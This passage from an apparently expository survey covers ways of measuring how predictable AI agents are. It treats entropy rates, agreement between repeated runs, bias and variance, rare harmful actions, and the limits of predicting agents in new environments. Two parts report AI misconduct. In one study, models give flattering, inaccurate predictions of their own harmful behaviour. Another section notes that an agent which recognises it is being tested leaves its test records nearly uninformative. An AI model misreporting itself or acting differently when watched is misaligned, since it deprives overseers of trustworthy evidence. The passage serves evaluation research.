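| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.379 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.528 | 0.382 |
| Llama-2 70B | 0.512 | 0.381 |
| Alpaca 7B | 0.466 | 0.392 |

GPT-4 had the highest score of the eight at low stakes and the lowest at high stakes, but the high-stakes differences are small. At the 99% threshold, nearly the whole score comes from wrong answers. This implies that the simulated person gave GPT-4 roughly a 62% chance of being right on questions it got wrong, and Alpaca about 61%. The result also depends on BERT's estimates of human beliefs and covers only models from 2023 or earlier.

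The individual mistakes are more informative. Llama-2 70B solved a problem about household saving but got a simple sum wrong. It tracked players who swapped positions in one soccer question but failed at a nearly identical one. This record would be surprising in a person, so people who judge a model as they would a person will expect it to succeed on some questions that it gets wrong.

### Predicting decisions from a model's beliefs

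A statistical predictor that learns from many of a model's answers can do much better. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) gave nine models 500 cases from each of three fields and asked 16 questions about each case. The models judged whether patients had kidney disease, whether a player in a party game was secretly the werewolf, and which version of a social science experiment would produce the higher result. Some questions asked for a probability and others for a decision, such as whether to accept a bet.

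Smolin and Wilder assumed that a single number z, the model's degree of belief, lies behind all 16 answers to a case. For yes-or-no decisions, they used

ln(P(yes) / P(no)) = α + β ln(z / (1 − z))

They estimated z for new cases from the model's probability judgments and used it to predict the model's decisions. They also estimated z from the decisions and used it to predict the probability judgments. For the most capable models, the predictions put pairs of answers in the right order 80–95% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The predictions were considerably worse for weaker models.

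β shows how much randomness remains in a model's decision once an observer knows its belief. Suppose α is zero and a model believes that an event has a probability of 0.6. With β = 1, it says yes 60% of the time, an entropy of 0.97 bits. With β = 10, it says yes 98% of the time, an entropy of 0.12 bits. The stronger models were closer to the second case, where beliefs on the same side of a threshold nearly always lead to the same decision.

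For the best models, answers to one direct question about probability had over 90% of the above-chance predictive power of all the other answers combined. Predictions for these models also remained accurate when the predictor had not trained on the field or on the way the decision was worded.

A model's belief about a case can change while it reasons. Smolin and Wilder had two models write five pieces of reasoning about each of 30 cases in each field, and sampled five probability judgments after each piece. About half the variation in the judgments within a case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. An observer who reads the reasoning therefore usually predicts the decision better than one who knows only the case.

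These results seem to conflict with the earlier finding that people's predictions became less reliable as AI systems became more capable, but the studies differ in what the predictors saw and what they predicted. Smolin and Wilder's predictor trained on about 320 cases per model and field, while Vafa and colleagues' participants saw one answer at a time. The first study predicted a model's decisions and the second predicted whether its answers were right, which can be hard to foresee even when the model decides consistently. More capable models may be easier to predict for someone with a long record of their behavior but harder for a casual user.

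### Models know little about their own behavior

An evaluator might hope to save effort by asking an agent what it will do. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) tested how well 12 language model versions from six companies predicted their own behavior on nine evaluations. One evaluation measured how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects, separately for each academic subject. Others covered lying under pressure, demographic bias and breaking the rules of a task. Blandfort and Pawar calculated the correlation between the rates the models predicted for themselves and the measured rates across conditions.

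| Basis of the prediction | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| The model's view of itself, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model's view of itself, after seeing its results in other conditions | 0.19 |
| A separate model's view, after seeing the same results | 0.28 |
| The model's view of itself, after seeing the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model's view of AI agents in general, after seeing those questions | 0.28 |
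| Other models' views of themselves, after seeing those questions | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured behavior | 0.53 |

Extra information improved predictions, but models predicted their own behavior no better when asked about themselves than when asked about AI agents in general. The average of other models' measured behavior was a much better predictor than a model's answers about itself. Larger and newer models were better at predicting how AI assistants behave, but not detectably better at identifying how they themselves differed from other assistants.

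The models' self-predictions were also flattering. They predicted rates of harmful behavior about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. Llama 3.3 70B predicted that it would never abandon a correct answer in any subject, although it sometimes did. Errors that shift every prediction equally don't change a correlation, but they would worsen the score on a forecast test.

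Other models' behavior does not always predict the target model's behavior well. On one test of whether agents obey a policy, the correlation between the two was −0.09, because the models broke the rules in different situations. Testing the target model on a small set of similar, newly written scenarios was also unreliable, with an average correlation of only 0.14 across the nine evaluations.

Blandfort and Pawar also trained models on records of the models' own behavior. This could improve the models' predictions of that behavior, but it also changed the behavior, so the predictions partly described the models as they were before training. The improvement did not carry over broadly to other kinds of behavior.

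These failures don't contradict Smolin and Wilder's success. A model's stated probability that a patient has kidney disease helps an observer predict its decisions about that patient. But when a model states its chance of giving in to a user, it is forecasting its own behavior, and it may have no better evidence for that than an outsider has.

### What people foresee besides low entropy

None of these experiments varied an agent's entropy rate and measured how well people predicted the agent, so they test the link between the two only indirectly. They do show that an agent with zero entropy for a fully informed observer isn't necessarily easy for people to predict. The routes Fisac and colleagues chose, the tank's attacks and Jha and colleagues' scripts all followed fixed rules, but people still made mistakes when predicting them.

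Behavior that follows a fixed rule can still be hard for people to predict, partly because the rule may depend on details they ignore. In *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models*, Druce, Niehaus and colleagues (2021) paired experienced players of the strategy game StarCraft II with an AI helper that failed on purpose in some situations. One rule made it stop attacking whenever an enemy was in the lower left quadrant and the player had an odd number of marines. Anyone who knew the rule could predict the failure, but some players rejected correct explanations because a human teammate would never behave this way.

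The players instead attributed human motives to simple behavior. When a helper attacked the nearest enemy, one player thought it wanted to "go for the biggest guy," and another thought a helper was afraid of large enemies. Druce and colleagues found that players' understanding did not improve significantly without explanations. After explanations, players made better choices about when to use the helper, and some moved their own units to draw enemies away from the quadrant where the helper would fail.

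People can predict an agent more easily when they recognize a goal it really pursues. If they know a robot is trying to take a short route, they can rule out most other routes, and its next move is easiest to predict when every alternative is clearly worse. But assuming a goal misleads people when the agent only appears to have it. Druce and colleagues trained an agent to play the video game Amidar, where it seemed to dodge enemies and seek points. When they removed enemies or moved the player to another part of the board, its score collapsed, because it had memorized good moves for familiar positions. An observer who assumed it was trying to avoid enemies would have predicted its moves well only until the game changed.

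Druce and colleagues suggest that a simpler, more consistent and less capable AI may make a better teammate than a complex one. Comparing how well people predict the impatient robot and the courier could directly test whether simplicity matters apart from low entropy. The two have the same entropy rate, but predicting the courier as well as the robot requires keeping track of odd and even steps, much like counting the marines. People who remember only the last step should therefore find the courier harder to predict. Showing the same people two-state robots with different chances of stopping would then test the effect of the entropy rate while keeping the required memory constant.

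## Using the scores in an evaluation of AI agents

Whether a predictability score is worth measuring depends on the decision it will inform. An operator may have to decide which tasks a person should check, whether to repeat a failed run, whether an agent is safe to release, or whether to move it to a new workplace. Low entropy is good evidence for some of these decisions but misleading for others.

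### Choosing which tasks to check

An operator who can't tell whether an agent's work is correct could run each task several times and check the tasks on which the runs disagree. Comparing the runs step by step is a crude way to measure disagreement, because once two runs diverge, the agent faces a different situation in each. *GraphACM* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares two runs only at states that both reached.

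A state includes the agent's surroundings and a summary of what it has already done or learned. In ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household chores, the state includes the agent's location, the object it holds, the commands it can give and the objects it has moved. The *agreement* at a state is the share of pairs of runs in which the agent took the same action there both times.

In one task, the agent had to put a saltshaker on a cabinet, and all ten runs succeeded. Five runs began by looking around and five by going straight to a countertop. Of the 45 pairs of runs, 20 began the same way, so the agreement at the first state is 20/45 = 0.44. All ten runs later reached a second countertop and were identical from there on, so the agreement at each of those states is 1. The operator can see from these scores that the runs differed only while the agent was searching, which a single score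 for the task would not show.

If the runs choose their actions independently, with probabilities p(a), then

expected agreement = Σ p(a)² = 2^(−H₂)

where H₂ is the *Rényi entropy of order two*, a relative of Shannon's entropy that gives less weight to rare actions. Two runs of the two-state robot that have both just driven agree with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. This gives a Rényi entropy of 0.29 bits, compared with a Shannon entropy of 0.47 bits. After a wait, both entropies are 1 bit.

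Agreement is easier to estimate than entropy from a few runs. For the agent with 20 equally likely trajectories, ten runs give a plug-in entropy that is 1.4 bits too low on average. The agreement among ten runs is 5% on average, which is the true probability that two runs of this agent match.

To score a whole task, Ma and colleagues weight the agreement S_v at each state by the number of runs n_v that reached it:

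S = Σ n_v S_v / (total number of actions in all runs)

A state that only one run reached counts as zero. They tested the score on three language models, with ten runs of each of 502 tasks from three benchmarks. They called a task solved if at least half of its runs succeeded, and calculated how often a solved task had a higher score than an unsolved one. Chance is 0.5, and the figures in the last three columns are averages over the three models:

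| Benchmark | Correlation of agreement with success rate | Agreement at shared states | Agent's stated confidence | Yagubyan's argument consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household chores) | 0.80 to 0.83 | 0.930 | 0.857 | 0.745 |
| AppWorld (calls to apps) | 0.57 to 0.74 | 0.831 | 0.797 | 0.804 |
| WebShop (online shopping) | 0.25 to 0.40 | 0.673 | 0.653 | 0.637 |

Agreement did best on average, at 0.81 compared with 0.77 for stated confidence. Agreement was a weak signal on WebShop, probably because every run there follows the same routine of searching, clicking on a product, choosing options and buying. Runs that buy the wrong product therefore look much like runs that buy the right one. On some WebShop tasks, the runs agreed closely and all ten failed.

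The best action alphabet depended on the benchmark. Ignoring actions' arguments lowered the overall average from 0.81 to 0.79. In ALFWorld, the destination matters because "go to" made up 41–60% of steps. In AppWorld, where agents called about 200 different functions, using only the function names did slightly better.

The score's success may come partly from the length of the runs. The score counts a run once for each state it visits, even if it returns there many times, but divides by the total number of actions. Suppose an agent goes back and forth between two shelves for 20 steps in each of ten identical runs. Agreement is perfect at both shelves, but the score is only (10 + 10)/200 = 0.1. Failed ALFWorld tasks took 46–48 steps on average, compared with 15–23 for solved ones. Without the division by length, the score ranked failed tasks above solved ones.

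None of the baselines used run length alone, although it can help predict success. In another study of ALFWorld, Lin and colleagues predicted success using only the number of steps taken so far and scored 0.76 for one model and 0.77 for another. An evaluator should compare the scores with a run-length baseline before attributing any predictive power to agreement between runs.

Repeating a task also has practical limits. Lin and colleagues point out that a second run that sends a message or deletes a file changes the environment instead of repeating the first. An operator can use agreement between runs in a simulation that resets each time, but rarely on live tasks with lasting effects.

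### Steps that are confident and wrong

A step can be wrong despite low entropy or harmless despite high entropy. Lin and colleagues argue this without measuring entropy, but their experiments with stated confidence show how common confident mistakes can be.

In these experiments, two small language models did ALFWorld chores with a limit of 50 steps. A hand-written planner calculated how far the agent was from its goal after each step, and a step that increased this distance counted as an error.

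| | Qwen3.5-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that succeeded | 51% | 32% |
| Average position of the first error | 35% of the way through | 20% of the way through |
| Stated confidence in the action that was the first error | 86% | 84% |
| Runs with an error that made up the lost distance | 60% | 63% |
| Runs with an error that still succeeded | 10% | 8% |

The agents often repaired the damage, but by then they had usually used too many steps to finish. An alarm that went off only when the agent expressed doubt would have missed many of these first errors.

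Qwen's stated chance of finishing the task was 12 percentage points too low over the first ten steps and 42 points too high over the last ten, and these errors partly cancel when all the steps are averaged together. Average entropy can similarly hide a short stretch of erratic behavior where mistakes do the most harm, so evaluators should also report entropy separately for early and late steps.

Combining scores from separate steps can also give the wrong result. Multiplying Qwen's success rates for the first 20 steps gives a 49% chance of getting that far without an error, but 62% of runs did. The product is too low because errors tend to occur in the same runs. Adding entropies fails for the same reason unless each one is conditioned on the earlier steps, as the chain rule requires.

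No single warning sign worked everywhere. On household chores, the number of steps taken predicted success better than the agents' own forecasts did. When Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 300 research questions in about three steps each, the number of steps was useless and the model's forecasts ranked its runs better. Those forecasts were still overconfident, by about 25 points in the early steps. Operators therefore have to test a warning sign on tasks like their own before relying on it.

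### Deciding whether to try again

Repeating a failed task helps only if the agent would act differently next time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, split a model's error into *bias*, which is the same in every run, and *variance*, which changes from run to run. For a test that an agent passes with probability p, the split is

1 − p = (1 − p)² + p(1 − p)

The left side is the error rate, the first term on the right is the squared bias, and the second is the variance. Hägele and colleagues call the variance's share of the total *error-incoherence*. For a single test it equals p, the pass rate:

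| Pass rate | Entropy of the result (bits) | Squared bias | Variance | Variance's share of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.47 | 0.81 | 0.09 | 10% |
| 90% | 0.47 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 90% |

These two agents have equally predictable results but very different shares, so the share doesn't measure unpredictability. A high share means failures are exceptions to what the agent usually does, and another attempt will probably work.

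Across many tasks, the share distinguishes agents with the same accuracy. Suppose two agents each pass half of their attempts on ten tasks. The first always solves the same five tasks and never solves the others, so its share is zero and repeating a task never changes the result. The second has an even chance on every task, so its share is 50%, and a second attempt at a failed task succeeds half the time.

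Hägele and colleagues used this squared version for coding tasks, where they recorded which software tests the agent's code passed. For multiple-choice questions, they split the average surprise at the correct answer:

E[−log f(correct)] = −log f̄(correct) + E[D(f̄‖f)]

Here f is the model's probabilities for the answers in one run. f̄ comes from averaging the logarithms of these probabilities and rescaling so that the results add up to one. The last term, the variance, is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between f̄ and the probabilities from a single run.

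Most tests used at least 30 samples per question. Variance made up a larger share of the error as models reasoned longer or took more actions. Harder questions often lead to longer reasoning, so another analysis split each question's runs at the median length. Variance's share was clearly higher in the longer runs, even though their accuracy was about the same as that of the shorter runs, so differences in difficulty between questions can't fully explain the increase.

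Among Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters, variance accounted for a smaller share of the error in larger models on easy questions. On the hardest questions, its share stayed level or rose with model size, although that trend was noisy. As the models grew, bias shrank at similar rates for easy and hard questions, while variance shrank much more slowly on the hard ones. Random errors can therefore make up a larger share of the total even as they decrease.

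An observer who had read the prompt could have predicted some of this variance, because each run of the multiple-choice tests used different worked examples.

Averaging several answers reduces variance but not bias. When Hägele and colleagues averaged groups of answers from OpenAI's o4-mini, the variance was inversely proportional to the size of the group. An operator can average answers to a question, but can rarely do the same with actions that can't be undone.

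Hägele and colleagues expect failures of advanced AI on complex tasks to resemble industrial accidents more than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. Their evidence is limited because the models date from 2025 or earlier and the tasks had clear targets that, in their view, matched what training rewarded. They acknowledge that bias could dominate if training rewarded the wrong thing, so an evaluator still needs to look for consistent harm.

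### Rare harmful actions

Entropy does not measure the effects of an agent's actions. An email agent that sends every customer's file to the wrong address has an entropy of zero, the score of a perfectly predictable agent. The score is correct, because everyone who has watched the agent knows what it will do, but it is not a reason to release the agent.

Entropy is also a poor detector of harm that happens only occasionally. Suppose an agent has one chance in each run to delete a customer's records, and does so with probability 1 in 10,000. If it otherwise always takes the same action at that step, the entropy of the step is

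0.0001 × 13.29 + 0.9999 × 0.00014 = 0.0015 bits

Raising the two-state robot's chance of stopping from 10% to 10.04% would change its entropy rate by about the same amount. After 1,000 steps, the margin of error for the robot's entropy rate is ±0.07 bits, almost 50 times as large as that change. The Rényi entropy would change by even less, 0.0003 bits, so agreement between runs is even worse at detecting the difference.

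The evaluator will probably never see the deletion in 100 test runs, because the probability that it happens in none of them is 0.9999^100, or 99%. To have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, she needs about 30,000 runs. If customers then use the agent a million times, the agent will delete records about 100 times.

A test record with no harmful actions puts an upper limit on the rate of harm. After 100 runs without a deletion, the evaluator can say with 95% confidence that the deletion rate is below about 3%. This limit is more useful than the entropy for deciding on a release, because it shows how high the deletion rate could still be.

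If the evaluator can read the model's token probabilities, she may find a dangerous action, such as a deletion, without waiting for the agent to take it. But she has to test the right situation, and many different texts may lead to the deletion, each with a tiny probability.

Surprise is more useful for monitoring an agent after its release. The deletion carries 13.3 bits of surprise when it happens, so a monitor that predicts the agent well could flag it and perhaps block it. The monitor would also flag unusual but harmless actions, and it would miss the email agent's harmful behavior, which is routine.

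Averages of harm have a similar weakness. Rabanser and colleagues define a safety score as

safety = 1 − (share of runs with a violation) × (average severity of the violations)

where severity runs from 0.25 to 1. An agent that causes the most severe kind of harm in 1% of its runs scores 0.99. Rabanser and colleagues therefore keep safety out of their overall reliability score, where averaging would hide such cases. Reporting it separately doesn't make rare harm easier to find, however. On the larger of their two benchmarks, five runs of each of 165 tasks give 825 runs, which would miss the 1-in-10,000 deletion 92% of the time.

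### Moving an agent to a new environment

An evaluator usually records an agent in one environment and wants to know how it will act in another. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) works out how far the records can support such a prediction. The paper assumes that the agent uses an internal model of the world to choose the action it expects to work best, and that this model correctly predicts the effects of each action in the original environment. The evaluator sees the agent's actions and their results but not the internal model.

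In their main example, an AI system chooses between two treatments, here called X and Y. A hospital wants to use the system for patients who also take a second drug, which gives all of them healthy blood pressure. Bellot and colleagues construct two internal models that fit every record of ordinary patients equally well:

| Patients | Internal model | Success expected with X | Success expected with Y | System's choice |
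|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Either | 40% | 60% | Y |
| Taking the second drug | First | 20% | 80% | Y |
| Taking the second drug | Second | 80% | 40% | X |

The two models make the same predictions for patients whose blood pressure is already healthy. They differ on how the other patients would respond if the drug changed their blood pressure, which the hospital has never observed. The system's choice has zero entropy for someone who knows which of the two models it uses. An evaluator who thinks the models are equally likely has one bit of uncertainty about the first patient who takes the drug.

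Bellot and colleagues call an agent *weakly predictable* in a new environment if the evaluator can rule out at least one action, and *strongly predictable* if she can rule out every action but one. With two treatments, the two terms mean the same thing, but with ten, a weakly predictable agent could still have nine possible choices. Weak predictability may be enough for safety if the evaluator can rule out the dangerous action.

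The first theorem gives an exact test for environments that differ by fixing a variable, such as blood pressure. The evaluator finds the cases in her records where the variable already had the fixed value and uses their observed results. For all other cases, she assumes the worst result for one action and the best for the other. She can rule out the second action only if the first still does better.

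In the hospital's records, 40% of patients already have healthy blood pressure. Treatment Y worked for all of them and treatment X for half. If Y failed for everyone else and X succeeded, Y would work for 40% of patients and X for 20% + 60% = 80%, so the evaluator can't rule out X. If the reverse were true, X would work for 20% and Y for 100%, so she can't rule out Y either.

If 90% of patients already had healthy blood pressure, and the success rates among them were the same, Y would work for at least 90% of patients and X for at most 45% + 10% = 55%. The evaluator could then be sure that the system would not choose X. The prediction is more reliable the more the new environment resembles situations that were common in the old one.

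The theorem implies that test records may be of little use when an agent can recognize a test. Suppose the variable is whether the agent sees signs of being tested, and the signs are present in almost every recorded run. The evaluator then has almost no cases that resemble ordinary use. The possible success rate of every action ranges from nearly 0% to nearly 100%, so the evaluator can't rule out any action from the records alone, however consistent the agent was during the test.

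Further results in the paper show what extra information helps:

- Records from several environments narrow the possibilities, provided the agent's model was correct in all of them.
- If the agent learns that something has changed but nobody knows how, the evaluator can't rule out any action.
- Knowing how the new population differs, such as how many patients have high or low blood pressure, can make some actions predictable again.

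The assumptions favor the evaluator. She can rule out less if the agent's beliefs about the original environment are slightly wrong or if it doesn't always choose the best action, and she can rule out nothing if it pursues a goal of its own with no known relation to the one she measures.

The analysis is pessimistic in that it allows every internal model that fits the records. An evaluator with good reason to reject some of those models can predict more. For example, the hesitant robot's separate scores for clear and blocked paths carry over to other buildings only if nothing else affects its choices, and records from one building can't confirm that. If such an assumption is doubtful, the evaluator should record the agent's behavior in the new environment before anyone relies on the score.

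### Predicting success instead of actions

For many decisions, the operator only needs to know whether the result will be acceptable, not what the agent will do. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* argues that acceptability is usually the better thing to predict, because people often use AI to get results they couldn't have produced or foreseen. In one of its examples, a client wants an original marketing speech, so high entropy is welcome, but also wants to know beforehand that the speech will be inoffensive and persuasive.

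The paper illustrates the idea with six self-driving systems that all have the same average performance, 62.5%. One system's performance depends mainly on how winding the road is, and another's depends mainly on fog. Passengers can avoid most failures of these two systems by checking the route or the weather. No simple rule describes when two other systems succeed or fail, so the same average is less useful to a passenger.

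The *PredictaBoard* benchmark scores a language model together with its assessor, the program that predicts the model's success. The operator sets an error tolerance, such as 5%, and the benchmark finds the largest share of tasks the operator can accept while keeping the error rate within that tolerance. It doesn't rank models by predictability alone, because a model that always fails is perfectly predictable and would come first.

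Suppose an agent solves 70 of 100 tasks, and its assessor picks out 60 tasks of which the agent solves 57. If the operator tolerates a 5% failure rate, they can give the agent those 60 tasks and handle the rest another way. A second agent also solves 70% of tasks, but its chance of success is the same on every task. No assessor can reliably pick out a group of tasks on which this agent fails only 5% of the time, so the operator cannot safely use it at that tolerance.

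The first results were modest. *PredictaBoard* paired each of 41 language models with 12 assessors, which were given the question but not the model's answer. Most assessors scored close to chance (0.5) at separating successes from failures, and the best scored about 0.7. The best pairs could accept a good share of questions at a 20% error tolerance, but this share dropped sharply at 10%. The share was also lower on questions of a different kind from the training questions. These assessors used only simple features of the text, so better ones might predict more accurately.

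Rabanser and colleagues use a broader set of twelve measures, covering consistency, robustness, predictability (the match between confidence and results) and safety. The robustness measures compare an agent's normal success rate with its rate when the evaluator makes some tool calls fail, changes data formats or rewords the instructions. Most of the 15 models handled failed calls and new formats well, but many were sensitive to rewording, which an entropy score from a single wording would miss.

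The profile also shows that better models aren't always more consistent. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, which Rabanser and colleagues attribute to larger models having more ways to solve a task. They recommend stricter requirements for agents that act without human review, since a coding assistant that fails unpredictably on 10% of tasks may still be useful if a programmer checks its work.

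An operator deciding which tasks to delegate should start with an assessor or a reliability profile. Entropy is more useful to people who have to act at the same time as the agent, such as workers who share a floor with a robot.

### A report on the two-state robot

Suppose an evaluator records the two-state robot in the hall where people will work beside it, and it acts there just as it did in an empty hall. She could report her results like this:

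| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | When a worker may cross the robot's path |
| Alphabet | Driving or waiting, one action per second |
| Environment | Main hall during working hours, one delivery task, current software version |
| Observer | Sees all of the robot's past actions but not its seed, and must predict before the next step |
| Computing power | Enough to count how often each action follows the last |
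| Data and estimator | 1,000 steps, plug-in estimate with one step of history, tested first on a simulated robot |
| Entropy rate | 0.56 bits per step, with a 95% interval of 0.49 to 0.63 |
| Entropy by situation | 0.47 bits after driving, 1 bit after waiting |
| Best possible guesses | Right 83% of the time |
| Real predictor | A shift manager who always gives driving a probability of 5/6 |
| Gap to the real predictor | 0.09 ± 0.04 bits on 1,000 new steps |
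| Collisions | None in 2,000 steps, so the rate is probably below 0.15% per step |

To measure the gap, the evaluator scores the manager's predictions and her own estimated probabilities on the same new steps. Much of the random variation affects both scores equally, so it cancels in the difference. She then needs about 900 steps for a standard error of 0.02 bits, compared with 4,400 if she subtracted a known entropy rate from the manager's average score.

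The collision record is too short to show that the hall is safe. At one step per second, a rate of 0.15% would mean about five collisions an hour, so the employer needs separate safety tests. The prediction figures only show when the robot is likely to stay where it is.

Suppose that once the robot has passed those tests, workers may cross its path only when the chance that it drives next is below 60%. In the first 1,000 steps, the robot waited about 167 times and drove on the next step half of the time. The 95% interval for the chance that it drives after a wait is 42% to 58%, which is entirely below 60%, so workers may cross then. They may not cross after a step of driving, because the chance that it drives again is about 90%.

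The entropy rate alone couldn't have settled this. If a software update made the robot drive after 90% of its waits, its entropy rate would fall from 0.56 to 0.47 bits. The robot would be more predictable, but workers would no longer have a moment when they could cross.
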